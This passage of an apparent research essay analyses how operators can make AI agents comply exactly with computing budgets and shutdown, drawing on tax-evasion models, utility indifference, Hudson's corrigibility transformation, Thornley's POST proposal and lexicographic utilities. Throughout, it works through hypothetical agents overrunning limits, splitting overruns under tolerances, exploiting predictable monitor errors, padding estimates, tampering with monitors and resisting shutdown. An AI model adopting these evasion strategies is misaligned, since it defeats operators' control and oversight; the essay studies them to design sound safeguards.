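In Allingham and Sandmo's model of tax evasion, the cost of evading starts at a positive rate, and the model gives a simple condition for when that rate is high enough. Let t be the tax rate, p the chance that the tax office discovers the evasion, and θ the rate that a discovered evader pays on hidden income. The taxpayer hides some income if

t > pθ

The first hidden dollar saves t in tax and costs pθ on average, which correspond to v and κ for the agent. Risk aversion does not appear in the condition because a taxpayer who has hidden nothing would have the same income whether or not the tax office investigated, so a dollar more or less would matter equally in both cases. Risk aversion affects how much the taxpayer hides after starting, as k does for the agent.

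Sandmo works through the case where the penalty rate is twice the tax rate. The taxpayer then evades whenever the chance of discovery is below one half. Since realistic audit rates are well below 10 per cent, critics have objected that under the model almost everyone would evade. In the earlier example, with a 30 per cent tax and a penalty rate θ of 60 per cent, a 10 per cent chance of audit means that the first hidden dollar costs 6 cents on average and saves 30. The cost is positive from the first dollar, but far too small to make full compliance optimal.

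Sandmo gives several reasons people may comply anyway. They may overestimate the chance of being caught. In most Western countries, employers also report wages directly to the tax office, so an employee who hides wages is almost certain to be caught, which raises the average cost of the first hidden dollar to 60 cents. Banks and companies often report interest and dividends too. Similarly, a meter outside the agent's control could enforce a computing limit better than a large penalty with occasional checks, because it brings the probability of detection, p, close to 1.

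He also considers taxpayers with a bad conscience. If hiding an amount e causes discomfort B(e), the condition for evading becomes

t > pθ + B′(0)/U′

where B′(0) is the extra discomfort from the first hidden dollar and U′ is the value of an extra dollar to a taxpayer who has hidden nothing. Sandmo calls the added term a "conscience tax". In the example, it would have to be worth at least 24 cents per dollar to prevent evasion. If discomfort grew only with the square of the amount hidden, B′(0) would be zero and conscience would not stop anyone from starting. An AI agent's trained aversion to resisting would work in the same way. It can secure exact compliance by itself only if the agent is averse to the first second of delay as well as to long delays.

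The model treats discovery as the same thing as conviction, but as Sandmo acknowledges, a court may not accept the tax office's assessment. Operators have a similar difficulty with small overruns, because a slow network could also make the handover of a processor 36 seconds late. If the firm notices half of all late handovers but attributes only a fifth of those to the agent, the effective chance of a penalty is one in ten.

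### Resistance up to a tolerated limit

An operator may decide to ignore small overruns because they aren't worth investigating. Suppose the firm penalises only overruns of more than 0.1 GPU-hours. If resistance below that level has no cost to the agent, any agent with a positive v will overrun by the full 0.1 hours. With the smooth cost (k = 1), an agent with v = 0.01 still overruns by 0.01 hours. An agent with v = 0.3 would overrun by 18 minutes without the penalty, but now stops at exactly six minutes if the penalty would reduce its payoff by more than 0.02.

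A tolerance therefore works like a slightly higher limit. If the firm can't accept more than 800 hours, it can announce a limit of 799.9 and tolerate overruns of up to 0.1 hours. The agent may still disobey the announced limit, but it stays within 800 hours. For many purposes that would be good enough, although the firm would have taught the agent that its stated limits aren't the real ones.

A tolerance becomes a problem when the agent can use it more than once. If a tolerance of 0.1 GPU-hours applies to each handover separately and there are 20 handovers a week, the agent can recover two GPU-hours a week without triggering a penalty. The firm can prevent this by adding the overruns together, but it needs a record that covers every kind of overrun, and it must decide when to reset the total. With a weekly reset, the agent can still take 0.1 GPU-hours each week, or 5.2 a year.

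Splitting resistance into small pieces can also change the other costs. Suppose the agent wants to recover 0.1 GPU-hours and each handover carries its own smooth cost, again with k = 1. Recovering the full amount at once costs 0.005. Recovering it in ten equal pieces costs only 0.0005 in total, because each piece costs a hundredth as much. A fee of 0.05 per GPU-hour adds up to 0.005 in both cases. A fixed cost of 0.005 per overrun rises to 0.05 in total, so splitting leaves the agent worse off. Operators who can't see how separate overruns add up should therefore prefer a fee or a fixed cost to the smooth cost.

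### A monitor that makes mistakes

A threshold is sharp only if the operator can measure resistance perfectly. Suppose instead that the firm's monitor estimates the weekly overrun with a random error, which follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 1 GPU-hour. The firm imposes a penalty P whenever the monitor shows an overrun of more than 3 GPU-hours. In this example, resisting has no other costs.

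With a perfect monitor, this agent could take 3 GPU-hours without risk. With the noisy one, any overrun makes an alarm slightly more likely, because the error might push the reading above 3. At r = 0, the chance of an alarm rises by about 0.00443 per GPU-hour, which is the height of the bell curve three standard deviations from its centre. The expected penalty therefore has a slope of 0.00443P at zero, and the first step of resistance doesn't pay if

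0.00443P ≥ v

So P must be at least about 226v. A monitor that tolerates readings up to 3 can still make exact compliance optimal, even though the expected cost has no corner anywhere, because the noise makes the expected cost rise with even a small amount of resistance.

It also has drawbacks. The monitor raises a false alarm in 0.135 per cent of weeks for a fully compliant agent. That is about one week in 740, or more than one a week for a firm running 1,000 agents. Moving the alarm level changes both figures a great deal:

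| Alarm level (GPU-hours) | False alarms | Smallest penalty that deters the first step | Average weekly penalty for a compliant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | about 18.5v | 0.42v |
| 3 | 0.135% | about 226v | 0.30v |
| 4 | 0.003% | about 7,500v | 0.24v |

A stricter alarm can deter the first step with a much smaller penalty, but that penalty doesn't deter large violations. The agent can never expect to lose more than P in a week, so if each extra GPU-hour is worth v, resisting by more than about P/v hours is worthwhile even when an alarm is certain. With an alarm level of 2 and a penalty of 18.5v, the agent would gain by taking back about 19 hours. With an alarm level of 3 and a penalty of 226v, it would have to take back more than about 226. The engineering firm's agent lost only 200, so recovering all of them wouldn't be worth the penalty. Resisting might still be worthwhile if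 the agent could get at a bigger pool of machines, or if the last few hours would let it finish something unusually valuable.

Better measurement eases the trade-off. If the standard deviation of the measurement error falls to 0.1 GPU-hours and the firm sets the alarm at 0.3, false alarms are as rare as before, but a penalty of about 22.6v deters the first step. The firm might still choose a larger penalty to deter large overruns. These figures assume that the agent can't predict the error. With the alarm at 3 GPU-hours, an agent that learns the monitor will read exactly 1 GPU-hour too low this week can take up to 4 hours without risk.

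### The cheapest way to resist

A fee on late handovers does not deter other forms of resistance. An agent complies fully only if the marginal cost at zero resistance is at least v for every method open to it. Suppose resistance costs the agent 0.05 per GPU-hour through slow handover, 0.03 through delay and 0.004 through padded estimates, plus the usual smooth cost for each. An agent with v = 0.01 hands over on time and starts no late jobs, but pads its estimates by 0.006 GPU-hours. Raising the handover fee a hundredfold would not change the amount of padding.

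An agent can also resist by interfering with the monitor, which can lower the cost of other methods of resistance. If the agent can make late handovers look on time, it avoids the fee on them, and its only cost of resisting by slow handover is the cost of interfering with the monitor.

Thornley gives a similar warning about training an agent to dislike interfering with its shutdown button. Developers might penalise it for blocking a human's access to the button until it reliably stops. But an advanced agent could also hide behaviour it expects people to object to, argue misleadingly against a shutdown, make threats, enlist other agents, build a decoy button, or create versions of itself that don't respond to the real one. Even if developers trained against each of these, they couldn't tell whether the agent had learned a general aversion or a collection of narrow ones. A narrow aversion raises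 κ for the methods that came up in training and leaves it near zero for the rest.

The aversion might also be strong enough in every training exercise but too weak when the agent finds an unusually good opportunity to achieve its goal. In the marginal model, v has then risen above κ. Thornley concludes that trained aversions can be at most part of a solution, which seems right where one failure could be disastrous. But for a computing budget, an aversion that makes agents comply exactly in most weeks and overrun by seconds in the rest would still be useful.

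Making every cost very high is also risky. Belouadah and colleagues mention that large penalties in training commonly lead to overly conservative behaviour. The engineering firm wants honest reports of unfinished work, but an agent extremely averse to anything that looks like padding might leave real work out of them.

### Patience

The benefits of resisting can last for a long time. Suppose that padding an estimate slightly gives the agent a slightly larger allowance in every later week, and that each GPU-hour of allowance recovered is worth 0.001 a week. The agent discounts the future by a factor δ, so something worth 1 now is worth δ if it comes a week later, δ² if it comes in two weeks, and so on. If the allowance lasts indefinitely, the marginal value of resisting now is

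v = 0.001 + 0.001δ + 0.001δ² + … = 0.001/(1 − δ)

The future gains from the first unit of resistance add up to 0.01 at δ = 0.9 and 0.1 at δ = 0.99. If that unit has a cost of κ = 0.05, the agent with δ = 0.9 complies and the agent with δ = 0.99 resists. The change happens at δ = 0.98, where the gains equal the cost. A designer who makes an agent more patient so that it plans long projects better could therefore cause it to resist despite a cost that used to deter it, without changing what it values in any single week.

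Thornley's Third Theorem links patience to resistance to shutdown more generally. It bears on the hope that agents will leave the shutdown button alone because interfering uses up resources. The theorem concerns an agent that gets a utility at each step until it shuts down. The agent has complete and consistent preferences and is patient, meaning it will sometimes accept less now in return for more later.

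Suppose that at some point the agent prefers carrying on to shutting down. Because it is patient, it would like carrying on even better if it took an early loss and later gained enough to more than make up for it. It therefore prefers carrying on with the early loss to shutting down without it, so it will give up something now to avoid a later shutdown. If it prefers to shut down, similar reasoning shows that it will give up something now to bring the shutdown about, and if it is indifferent, both results follow. A more patient agent will give up more.

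Thornley illustrates this with the fact-discovering agent. Suppose it would rather discover 101 facts at the second step than 50 at the first, which requires little patience. It will then forgo all 50 facts at the first step if that lets it keep running and discover 101 at the second step instead of shutting down. If it discounts by a constant factor δ, it will forgo up to 90 facts when δ = 0.9 and up to 99 when δ = 0.99.

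The theorem concerns an agent that stands to lose everything it would have done after shutdown. An agent facing a 20 per cent cut in computing has less at stake, so it would probably sacrifice less to avoid the cut. The theorem also doesn't establish how much effort interference would take. It shows that an amount of effort that deters an impatient agent may not deter a patient one, and that useful agents need some patience.

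A more patient agent gives more weight to some costs as well as to the gains. If the agent incurred κ every week to keep its larger allowance, a higher δ would scale the gain and the cost equally and leave its choice unchanged. A permanently tighter budget as punishment for resisting also matters more to a patient agent, whereas a one-off cost does not. Operators could try to match lasting gains with lasting penalties, but this works only if the agent expects them to discover the resistance and keep the penalty in place.

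The other possibility is to make agents less patient, for instance by giving them less reward in training for what they achieve later. Thornley regards this as promising but notes that each increase in impatience makes an agent less useful, and that even a minimally patient agent will in some cases accept a cost to interfere. Thornley sees the key question for this approach as whether people can keep the actual cost of interference above the highest cost the agent would accept.

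## Removing the agent's preference about being restricted

Costs deter resistance by outweighing v. Another approach is to keep the costs unchanged and make v zero, so that even a smooth cost is enough for exact compliance. It is hard to get v to zero and keep it there while the agent still cares about its work.

### Compensating the agent

The oldest proposal of this kind is utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong put forward for the shutdown problem. Arbital's *Utility indifference*, a reference article, describes how it works. The agent has one utility function for worlds where nobody presses the button and another for worlds where somebody does. Adding a constant to a utility function doesn't change which actions it favours, so designers can add a payment to the second function:

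θ = (best expected value if the button stays unpressed) − (best expected value if someone presses it)

The agent now expects to do equally well either way, so it has no reason to influence the button.

Suppose a week with 1,000 GPU-hours is worth 100 units to the engineering firm's agent and a week with 800 is worth 70. Paying the agent 30 units whenever the cut applies removes its reason to oppose the cut. It doesn't remove the agent's reason to exceed the 800-hour limit, because the agent receives the 30 units anyway and 801 hours are still worth more than 800. To make an extra hour at the limit worth nothing to the agent, the payment has to depend on how many hours the agent goes without.

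Suppose the agent earns a credit of w for each withheld GPU-hour that it does not recover. Recovering an hour gains v and loses w, so the marginal value of resisting is ε = v − w. If each of the 200 lost hours was worth 0.15, a credit of 0.15 makes the agent indifferent to recovering them. A credit of 0.148 leaves ε = 0.002, and under the smooth cost the agent resists by ε/k. With k = 1, that is 0.002 GPU-hours, or about seven seconds, compared with nine minutes without a credit. If the credit is 0.16, the agent would rather leave processors idle than use them.

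Compensation works much better alongside a kinked cost. A fee of κ = 0.05 per GPU-hour can't deter this agent by itself, since v is 0.15. With the credit in place, the fee only has to cover any amount by which the credit falls short of v, so the agent complies fully for any credit of 0.10 or more. The operator therefore needs only a rough estimate of v.

According to Arbital, designers can't set the right payment in advance because they can't foresee the best plans open to an agent. Armstrong's payment therefore adjusts to the agent's own expectations, which creates a problem that Yudkowsky and Fallenstein identified. Suppose the agent could save a little effort by deleting the software that lets it work well on 800 hours. This would lower the value of a restricted week from 70 to 20, but the payment would rise from 30 to 80, so the total would still be 100. The agent would save the effort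 and lose nothing, so it deletes the software. In the shutdown case, an agent that can modify itself would have no reason to keep its shutdown function. If the agent instead ignores future changes in the payment, it will disapprove of what its later self does.

Thornley adds that Armstrong's agents behave as if certain that nobody will shut them down, so they make long-term investments even when shutdown will almost certainly come before the investments pay off. An agent compensated for a budget cut could likewise plan as if it were sure to have 1,000 hours.

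Another version gives the two utility functions fixed weights, for example 75 per cent for the button staying unpressed and 25 per cent for a press, whatever the real chances are. The agent then can't gain by making a press more or less likely, but it can gain by choosing the circumstances in which the button is pressed. In one of Arbital's examples, the agent buys a lottery ticket and commits to pressing the button if the ticket loses. The agent then calculates that the ticket has a 75 per cent chance of winning. Arbital treats utility indifference as an open problem.

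### A premium for accepting

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2025) avoids the need for exact compensation by adding a small premium. The transformation turns an existing goal into one that gives the agent no incentive to avoid updates. An update is a change to the agent's goal made through a proper channel, and shutdown counts as a change to the goal of shutting down.

The construction first lets the agent reject updates without giving anything up, so that each action specifies what to do and whether to accept an update if one comes. The agent predicts how well each action would serve its original goal if it rejected updates. Under the new goal, it immediately receives this predicted value as its reward, whether or not it rejects updates. Finally, it receives a constant bonus δ for accepting, where δ can be any positive number.

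Suppose that completing a task is worth 100, unplugging the off-switch costs 2, and a human is going to ask the agent to stop. With δ = 1, the agent's four options have these values:

| Action | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the switch, reject the request | 100 | 100 |
| Leave the switch, accept the request | 0 | 101 |
| Unplug the switch, reject the request | 98 | 98 |
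| Unplug the switch, accept the request | 98 | 99 |

Under the new goal, the agent leaves the switch alone and stops when asked. Errors in its predictions don't weaken the incentive to accept, because the agent uses the same prediction to value both accepting and resisting. If completing the task is really worth 60 and not 100, accepting is still worth 1 more than resisting. In utility indifference, the designers must match two separately estimated quantities, and any mismatch gives the agent a reason to seek or avoid being restricted.

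The premium rewards only the yes-or-no decision to accept. Only the cost of 2 deters the agent from unplugging the switch, and Hudson acknowledges in a footnote that the goal does not strictly discourage preventing updates at zero cost. The agent would have no reason to interfere by degrees at a smooth cost, since interference gains it nothing. But if it wrongly predicts a gain of ε per unit of interference, it will again interfere by ε/k, regardless of δ.

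For a budget, the more serious limitation is that the transformed goal favours the same actions as the original one, apart from the choice to accept. Hudson proves this under some conditions and presents it as an advantage, because the agent performs as well as before until an update arrives. But the transformation removes the agent's motive to resist having its goal changed and leaves v unchanged, so an agent could accept a budget cut, collect δ, and then hand its processors back 36 seconds late because the extra computing helps its task.

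Hudson tested the transformation in gridworlds, which are simulated boards that an agent crosses square by square. In one, an agent on its way to a target had to cross a square that sent a proper shutdown signal 90 per cent of the time. Agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown in 89 and 92 per cent of test runs in two versions of the board. Agents with ordinary training learned to reject the signal, so they accepted shutdown in only 6 and 8 per cent of runs. The premium was not tiny in this test, since δ was 8 and reaching the target earned 32.

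In a second experiment, agents collected fruit, and picking certain fruit triggered an update. Agents with a large reward for being updated, on top of their ordinary goals, often passed over ripe fruit beside them to look for fruit that would trigger an update. An overgenerous credit for lost computing causes the same failure. The transformed goal largely avoided it because the premium depends on accepting an update if one comes, and the agent doesn't get more by causing one.

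### Making resources matter less

A weaker option is to make extra resources worth very little. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), a report from a research organisation, proposes training AI systems so that each additional dollar or unit of computing matters less to them than the one before. The aim is to make rebellion unattractive. In the report's main example, a system with wealth of w dollars has the utility function

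u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w)

It would prefer a 51 per cent chance of about $394 to a 50 per cent chance of controlling the universe.

This function is nearly flat at high wealth, but never completely flat. An extra dollar is worth 0.01 units to a system with nothing, about 0.0002 to one with $394, and about 0.0000005 to one with $1,000. Under a smooth cost, resistance shrinks in the same proportion and stays above zero. A small kinked cost would stop a rich system from resisting, as long as the cost isn't a loss of resources. If the operator charges two cents for an overrun that brings in one cent, greater wealth makes both amounts matter less, but the charge still outweighs the gain.

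A strongly risk-averse system can prefer a small violation to cooperation. Forethought considers a system that can either cooperate for a 51 per cent chance of $394 or steal $10 with a 99 per cent chance of success. With the function above, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.50 and stealing 0.09. If the 0.01 in the exponent becomes 0.1, cooperating has an expected utility of 0.51 and stealing 0.63, so the system steals. Forethought recognises that this limits how much risk aversion developers should give their systems. The limit matters more for an operator who wants exact compliance, because too much risk aversion makes a small and fairly safe theft attractive.

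### Preferences only between runs of the same length

Thornley's proposal trains the agent not to compare the value of shutdown with the value of continuing, instead of trying to balance the two. A trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from start to shutdown. An agent with Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST) has many preferences among trajectories of equal length and none between trajectories of different lengths. It might prefer making five paperclips in an hour to making four in an hour, but have no preference between either of these and making a hundred in a day.

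Such preferences are incomplete, so the agent still lacks a preference after an improvement that would break an exact tie. Thornley compares this to someone who picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always chooses mint with chips over plain mint. This is an ordinary pattern, and the revealed-preference argument has the same one. A bad enough change, such as adding raisins, would eventually give the ice cream customer a preference, but no change of any size gives a POST agent a preference between lives of different lengths. The designers therefore don't have to find a balance point, and a later change in what the agent's tasks are worth can't create such a preference.

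Thornley argues that choosing at random between short and long lives does not make a capable agent likely to resist shutdown at random, because such an agent never chooses between definite lengths. Whatever it does, every possible length has some chance. The chance of early shutdown might be 1 per cent if it resists and 99 per cent if it allows shutdown, but the same lengths are possible either way.

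To settle choices of this kind, Thornley adds another principle. If a shop spins a wheel to decide which free ice cream you get, and you have no preference among the flavours on it, you wouldn't pay the owner a dollar to bias the wheel. Similarly, an agent with no preference between different lengths won't give anything up to make one of them more likely. Thornley proves that POST, extended to choices under uncertainty, and this principle together imply neutrality, which means the agent never gives anything up to shift probability between earlier and later shutdown.

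#### Allow or resist

Thornley considers an agent that cares only about paperclips. If it allows shutdown, it makes one paperclip first. It then has a 90 per cent chance of shutting down and a 10 per cent chance of continuing and making two more. If it resists, it has no time to make the first paperclip, but its chance of continuing rises to 90 per cent.

| | Allow | Resist |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of early shutdown | 90% | 10% |
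| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 2 |
| Expected paperclips | 1.2 | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each possible shutdown time. If shutdown is early, allowing it gives one paperclip and resisting gives none. If shutdown is late, allowing it gives three and resisting gives two. Allowing shutdown is better in both cases, so the neutral agent does so, even though it expects to make fewer paperclips than if it resisted.

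The same holds when resistance comes in degrees. Suppose the agent can raise its chance of continuing by any amount r by giving up 5r² paperclips. The maximiser values each unit of added probability at two paperclips, so it chooses r = 0.2 and raises its chance from 10 to 30 per cent. The neutral agent doesn't value the added probability and counts only the 5r² paperclips it would lose at either length, so it chooses r = 0. For this kind of resistance, neutrality gives exact compliance when the loss grows smoothly with r.

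The general condition, Resisting Shutdown is Costly (ReSIC), requires that for every available way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown has the same possible lengths, is at least as good for the agent at each length, and is better at one or more. If ReSIC holds, a neutral agent never resists, provided it also never chooses an option it likes less than another available one. Thornley expects ReSIC to hold in almost all situations, since resisting uses time, energy and computing that the agent could put towards its goal. This leaves open whether the first bit of resistance uses any of these resources.

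#### Where neutral agents still resist

ReSIC can fail by accident. Thornley imagines an agent that builds a paperclip factory in the most convenient place, which happens to be on top of its shutdown button. The agent gives up nothing by blocking the button, so neutrality doesn't discourage it. Having several independent ways to shut the agent down would make it unlikely to block them all by accident.

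The condition can also fail because an agent that resists and finds itself still running may conclude that it is powerful and can therefore make more paperclips. Thornley's earlier example of resisting with many resources or with few shows this. The agent makes 10 paperclips in total if it resists with many resources and survives, and 11 if it resists with few and survives, because surviving with few is even stronger evidence of power.

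| | Allow | Resist, many resources | Resist, few resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of continuing | 10% | 90% | 10.01% |
| Paperclips if shutdown is early | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Paperclips if shutdown is late | 3 | 10 | 11 |

A neutral agent prefers resisting with few resources to resisting with many, because using few is as good if shutdown is early and better if it is late. But neutrality does not rank resisting with few resources against allowing shutdown, which is better in one case and worse in the other. Thornley's stronger condition, Neutrality+, does rank them. Under this condition, the agent adds up an option's values for each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. If the agent weights both times equally, allowing shutdown scores 4 and resisting with few resources scores 11, so the agent resists, even though this only raises its chance of continuing by 0.0001.

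This is a small amount of resistance from an agent designed to have no preference about the outcome. Thornley expects such cases to be rare, for two reasons. Surviving after allowing shutdown would also be good news for the agent, since it suggests that people are content to let it keep running. And evidence about the agent's power matters less as the agent learns how powerful it is.

The agent can also arrange in advance to resist only when its prospects are good. In an example that Thornley adapts from Soares and colleagues, an agent faces a 50 per cent chance of a long run earning $2, a 40 per cent chance of a short run earning $2, and a 10 per cent chance of a long run earning $5. It can build a robot that will turn most of the short runs into $5 long runs, which lowers the chance of a short run to 10 per cent and raises the chance of a $5 long run to 40 per cent. Average earnings in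 a long run then rise from $2.50 to about $3.33, while those in a short run stay at $2. A neutral agent will build the robot if it is free, and under Neutrality+ with equal weights it will pay up to about 42 cents.

The marginal argument applies here in its original form. Converting a small fraction of the short runs into long ones raises the average for long runs at a positive rate, so a little of this resistance is worthwhile if its cost function is smooth. Thornley responds that the agent must be able to commit itself before the news arrives, which operators can make costly. Once the news arrives, a neutral agent has no reason to give anything up for a longer run.

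### Training results and performance

To train POST, developers give an agent less reward for repeatedly choosing runs of the same length, and prevent it from seeing or remembering which lengths it chose before. Its best policy is then to choose lengths at random and do as well as it can within each. In 2025, Thornley and four co-authors tested this in gridworlds with coins to collect and a button that delayed the end of the run. Agents with ordinary training pressed the button almost every time. Agents with the new reward pressed it about half the time, and took the most valuable coin they could reach whether or not they pressed it.

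The tests measure randomness by Shannon entropy:

Neutrality = −Σ p log₂ p

where p is the probability of each length. With two lengths, the maximum score is 1, for an even split. Cullen and colleagues extended the work to deep reinforcement-learning agents in 2026, and according to Thorstad, these agents achieved near-optimal neutrality. Near the maximum, the score is not very sensitive. An agent that chooses one length 60 per cent of the time scores 0.97, and at 70 per cent it scores 0.88. For POST this imprecision does little harm, because Thornley counts any random choice as a lack of preference, whatever the odds. The results do not show whether a capable agent would refuse to pay a small cost to avoid shutdown, which takes the further principle about costs.

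Thorstad objects that these agents are neutral about something that matters. In his example, a run lasts two steps, and pressing the button adds three more, enough to collect a second coin. An ordinary agent presses the button and takes both coins, but a neutral one does so only some of the time. The researchers' measure of usefulness misses this loss because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in a run of the same length. If the longer run offered 1,000 coins and the shorter one a single coin, an agent choosing evenly between them would average about 500 and still receive the maximum score. Thorstad notes that Cullen and colleagues are aware of this problem.

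Thornley expects deployed agents to be uncertain how long they will run, in which case neutral agents wouldn't choose at random. They would still perform worse because they ignore how their actions affect their chances of continuing. In Thornley's example, an agent can earn its user $1 by working, with a 1 per cent chance of being shut down straight afterwards, or $2 by stealing, with a 99 per cent chance. If it continues, it earns another $100. Working earns $100 on average and stealing $3, but the neutral agent steals because stealing earns a dollar more whether or not the agent is shut down. Thornley replies that the agent will at least let people shut it down and retrain it to care about not stealing. Neutral agents can still invest for the long term, as long as the investment doesn't depend on changing the odds of shutdown.

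Whether this loss is worth accepting depends on how likely agents are to resist shutdown without POST, and Thorstad thinks researchers have overstated the case that this is likely. A further drawback for budget limits is that the threat of shutdown doesn't deter a neutral agent. The engineering firm therefore can't enforce a budget by threatening to switch off any agent that overruns, and has to rely on fees or other penalties that affect the agent's work however long it runs.

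### A computing cap is not a shutdown

POST alone does not stop an agent from resisting a budget cut. The firm's agent can run until Friday evening on either 800 or 801 GPU-hours, so both runs have the same length. POST therefore allows the agent to strictly prefer 801, and a useful agent usually will. Its v is then positive, and it overruns by v/k as before.

One of Thornley's arguments for POST shows this. Thornley argues that a neutral agent will take care to avoid damage, even though it doesn't care how long it lasts. In the example, a rubbish-collecting robot can cross a road through traffic or wait. If it crosses, it has an even chance of earning 4 units before a scheduled shutdown or being hit and earning nothing, for an average of 2. If it waits, it earns 3 for certain. Shutdown comes at the same time in every case, so the robot compares the averages and waits. Thornley defines shutdown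 narrowly, as receiving a particular signal, so that neutral agents will take care to avoid other kinds of incapacity. A cap on computing is a mild incapacity of this sort, so the same agent will take care to avoid it.

Designers could try to make the agent lack preferences about its capacity as well. Thornley mentions in a footnote, citing Zhi-Xuan and co-authors (2024), that conditions like POST could apply wherever an agent should have preferences within certain contexts but not between them. For a budget, the result would depend on how the designers divide up the contexts.

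They could group weeks by the number of GPU-hours the agent uses. The agent would then have no preference between using 800 hours and 801, but it would also have none between 100 and 800. If starting an idle processor took any effort, the agent wouldn't do it, and the firm would get little work from the agent.

Grouping weeks by the limit that the operator announces would keep the agent productive. The agent would prefer better designs under either limit but give up nothing to influence which limit applied, so it would have no reason to pad its estimates to win an exemption. But it would also make no effort to tell the operator that an important simulation really does need 900 hours. And within a week limited to 800 hours, it would still prefer to use 801 and hand over its processors late.

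A third option is to put all weeks within the limit into one group and give each size of overrun its own group. The agent would then value every hour up to 800 but have no preference about going further, which exact compliance seems to require. In practice, each overrun group would have to cover a narrow range of sizes, and within that range the agent would still prefer more computing to less.

Even with very fine bands, this agent complies only if exceeding the limit is the option that takes effort, because it won't spend effort either to exceed the limit or to stay within it. If handing back a processor takes a few seconds of work and keeping it takes none, the agent keeps it. The firm could fix this with a timer that releases the processors automatically, because the agent would then have to spend effort to keep them.

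## Giving compliance absolute priority over the task

An agent with no preference between obeying a limit and exceeding it does whichever takes less effort. A stricter design makes compliance matter more to the agent than any gain on its task. The agent first finds the options in which it resists least, and considers its task only to choose among those. Philosophers call this lexical priority because dictionaries order words the same way, using the second letter only when the first letters match.

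### No price for resistance

Each of the engineering firm's possible weeks has two scores, one for compliance (−r) and one for the value of the simulations (V). An agent that gives compliance lexical priority prefers a week with r = 0 and V = 0 to a week with r = 0.001 and V = 1,000, or even 1,000,000. If the agent instead faced a fee of κ per GPU-hour, any gain above 0.001κ would justify that overrun, but under lexical priority no finite gain would, as if the marginal cost at zero were infinite.

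Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain why ordinary expected-utility theory excludes such preferences. Its continuity axiom requires that if an agent ranks three options, some gamble between the best and the worst is exactly as good as the middle one. If the best is a compliant week worth 100, the middle a compliant week worth nothing, and the worst an overrun, continuity implies that the agent would accept some small chance of an overrun to get the better week. Shakerinava and colleagues replace continuity with their "Safety First" axiom, under which any chance of the unsafe outcome, however small, makes an option worse than every safe one.

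Hausner proved in 1954 that an agent that satisfies all the standard axioms except continuity still maximises expected utility, but each utility is a list of numbers compared in dictionary order. Such utilities are non-Archimedean, which means that enough small amounts don't always add up to more than a large one. When compliance comes first in the list, no amount of task value adds up to one unit of compliance.

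In an example from Shakerinava and colleagues, an agent takes four steps across a small map on which some moves carry a 10 per cent chance of disaster. At one position, it passes up a high reward because the other direction is safer. At another, the two directions are equally safe, so it goes for the reward.

When resistance and task value both vary continuously, no single numerical scale can reproduce a lexical ranking. Each level of resistance would need its own interval on the number line to hold all the possible task values, and the line can't fit a separate interval for every level. If there are only a few levels of resistance and task value has a maximum, a large enough bonus for complying gives the same ranking.

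### A bonus for obeying a shutdown instruction

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) starts with a bonus of this kind and argues that it has to become infinite. In the paper's model, a robot helps a human who has told it either to shut down or to carry on. The robot should never block a shutdown she wants or cause one she doesn't want. Its ranking of ways to do the task should not depend on whether it shuts down, and its preference about shutting down should not depend on how it does the task. The paper proves that the robot's utility must then be the sum of a task part and a shutdown part, and that the shutdown part must depend on what the human said. The simplest version adds a bonus γ for following her instruction, which works if γ is larger than any difference in task value.

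Suppose a task is worth between 0 and 10 units. An obedience bonus γ of 11 outweighs any single task, but if blocking one shutdown lets the robot finish three tasks, it could gain 30. The number of tasks has no upper limit, so no finite γ is safe in every case. An infinite γ would leave the robot unable to tell good work from bad, because infinity plus 1 equals infinity plus 10. Benavoli and colleagues therefore give the robot a lexicographic utility, with obedience as the first number and the task as the second.

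Their argument compares a single bonus with a growing number of tasks. An operator who limits computing can penalize the agent per GPU-hour, so the penalty grows with the gain. A finite penalty rate is then enough if the operator knows an upper bound on what a GPU-hour could be worth to the agent. The case for an infinite scale is stronger where nobody can give such a bound.

Benavoli and colleagues also warn against learning the whole ranking from people's choices. If the data omit what the human asked for, the robot learns to favour whichever setting people chose more often, and will then tend to cause or prevent shutdowns regardless of instructions. They suggest building in the priority for shutdown and learning only the task values. They leave implementing lexicographic utilities to future work.

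### Five scores with fixed weights

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) gives a more detailed design, in which an assistant has five separate scores, called "utility heads". In the basic model, the assistant chooses once whether to act immediately and disable its off switch, propose the action and wait for a human to approve it, or turn itself off. It can also send the human a message.

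The assistant multiplies each of its scores by a weight and adds the results. The weights must differ by enough that the task can never outweigh the safety scores. How much they must differ depends on the smallest nonzero impact the assistant can have. The table gives weights that meet Nayebi's conditions if the task is worth between −1 and 1, for smallest nonzero impacts of 0.5 and 0.01.

| Score | What raises it | Weight (0.5) | Weight (0.01) |
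|---|---|---|---|
| Deference | Waiting for approval | 10 | 304 |
| Switch access | Leaving the off switch as likely to work as before | 7 | 203 |
| Truthfulness | Making only true statements | 6 | 202 |
| Low impact | Leaving other goals as achievable as before | 5 | 201 |
| Task | Doing the job well | 1 | 1 |

Theorem 1 shows that with suitable weights, every optimal policy waits for approval, preserves the switch, tells the truth, has no measured impact, and does the task as well as possible within those limits. The result is exact, but it covers only one decision and assumes the assistant has the correct scores.

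The proof shows that any policy that breaks a rule can be improved. If the assistant sometimes acts without approval, replacing each such move with waiting raises deference from −1 to 1, a gain of 20 under the first set of weights. The assistant loses at most 12 on truthfulness, 5 on impact and 2 on the task, so it gains at least 1 overall. Similarly, removing an impact of 0.5 gains 2.5 and loses at most 2 on the task. If an impact could be as small as 0.1, removing it would gain only 0.5, and the argument would fail.

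#### Scores learned with error

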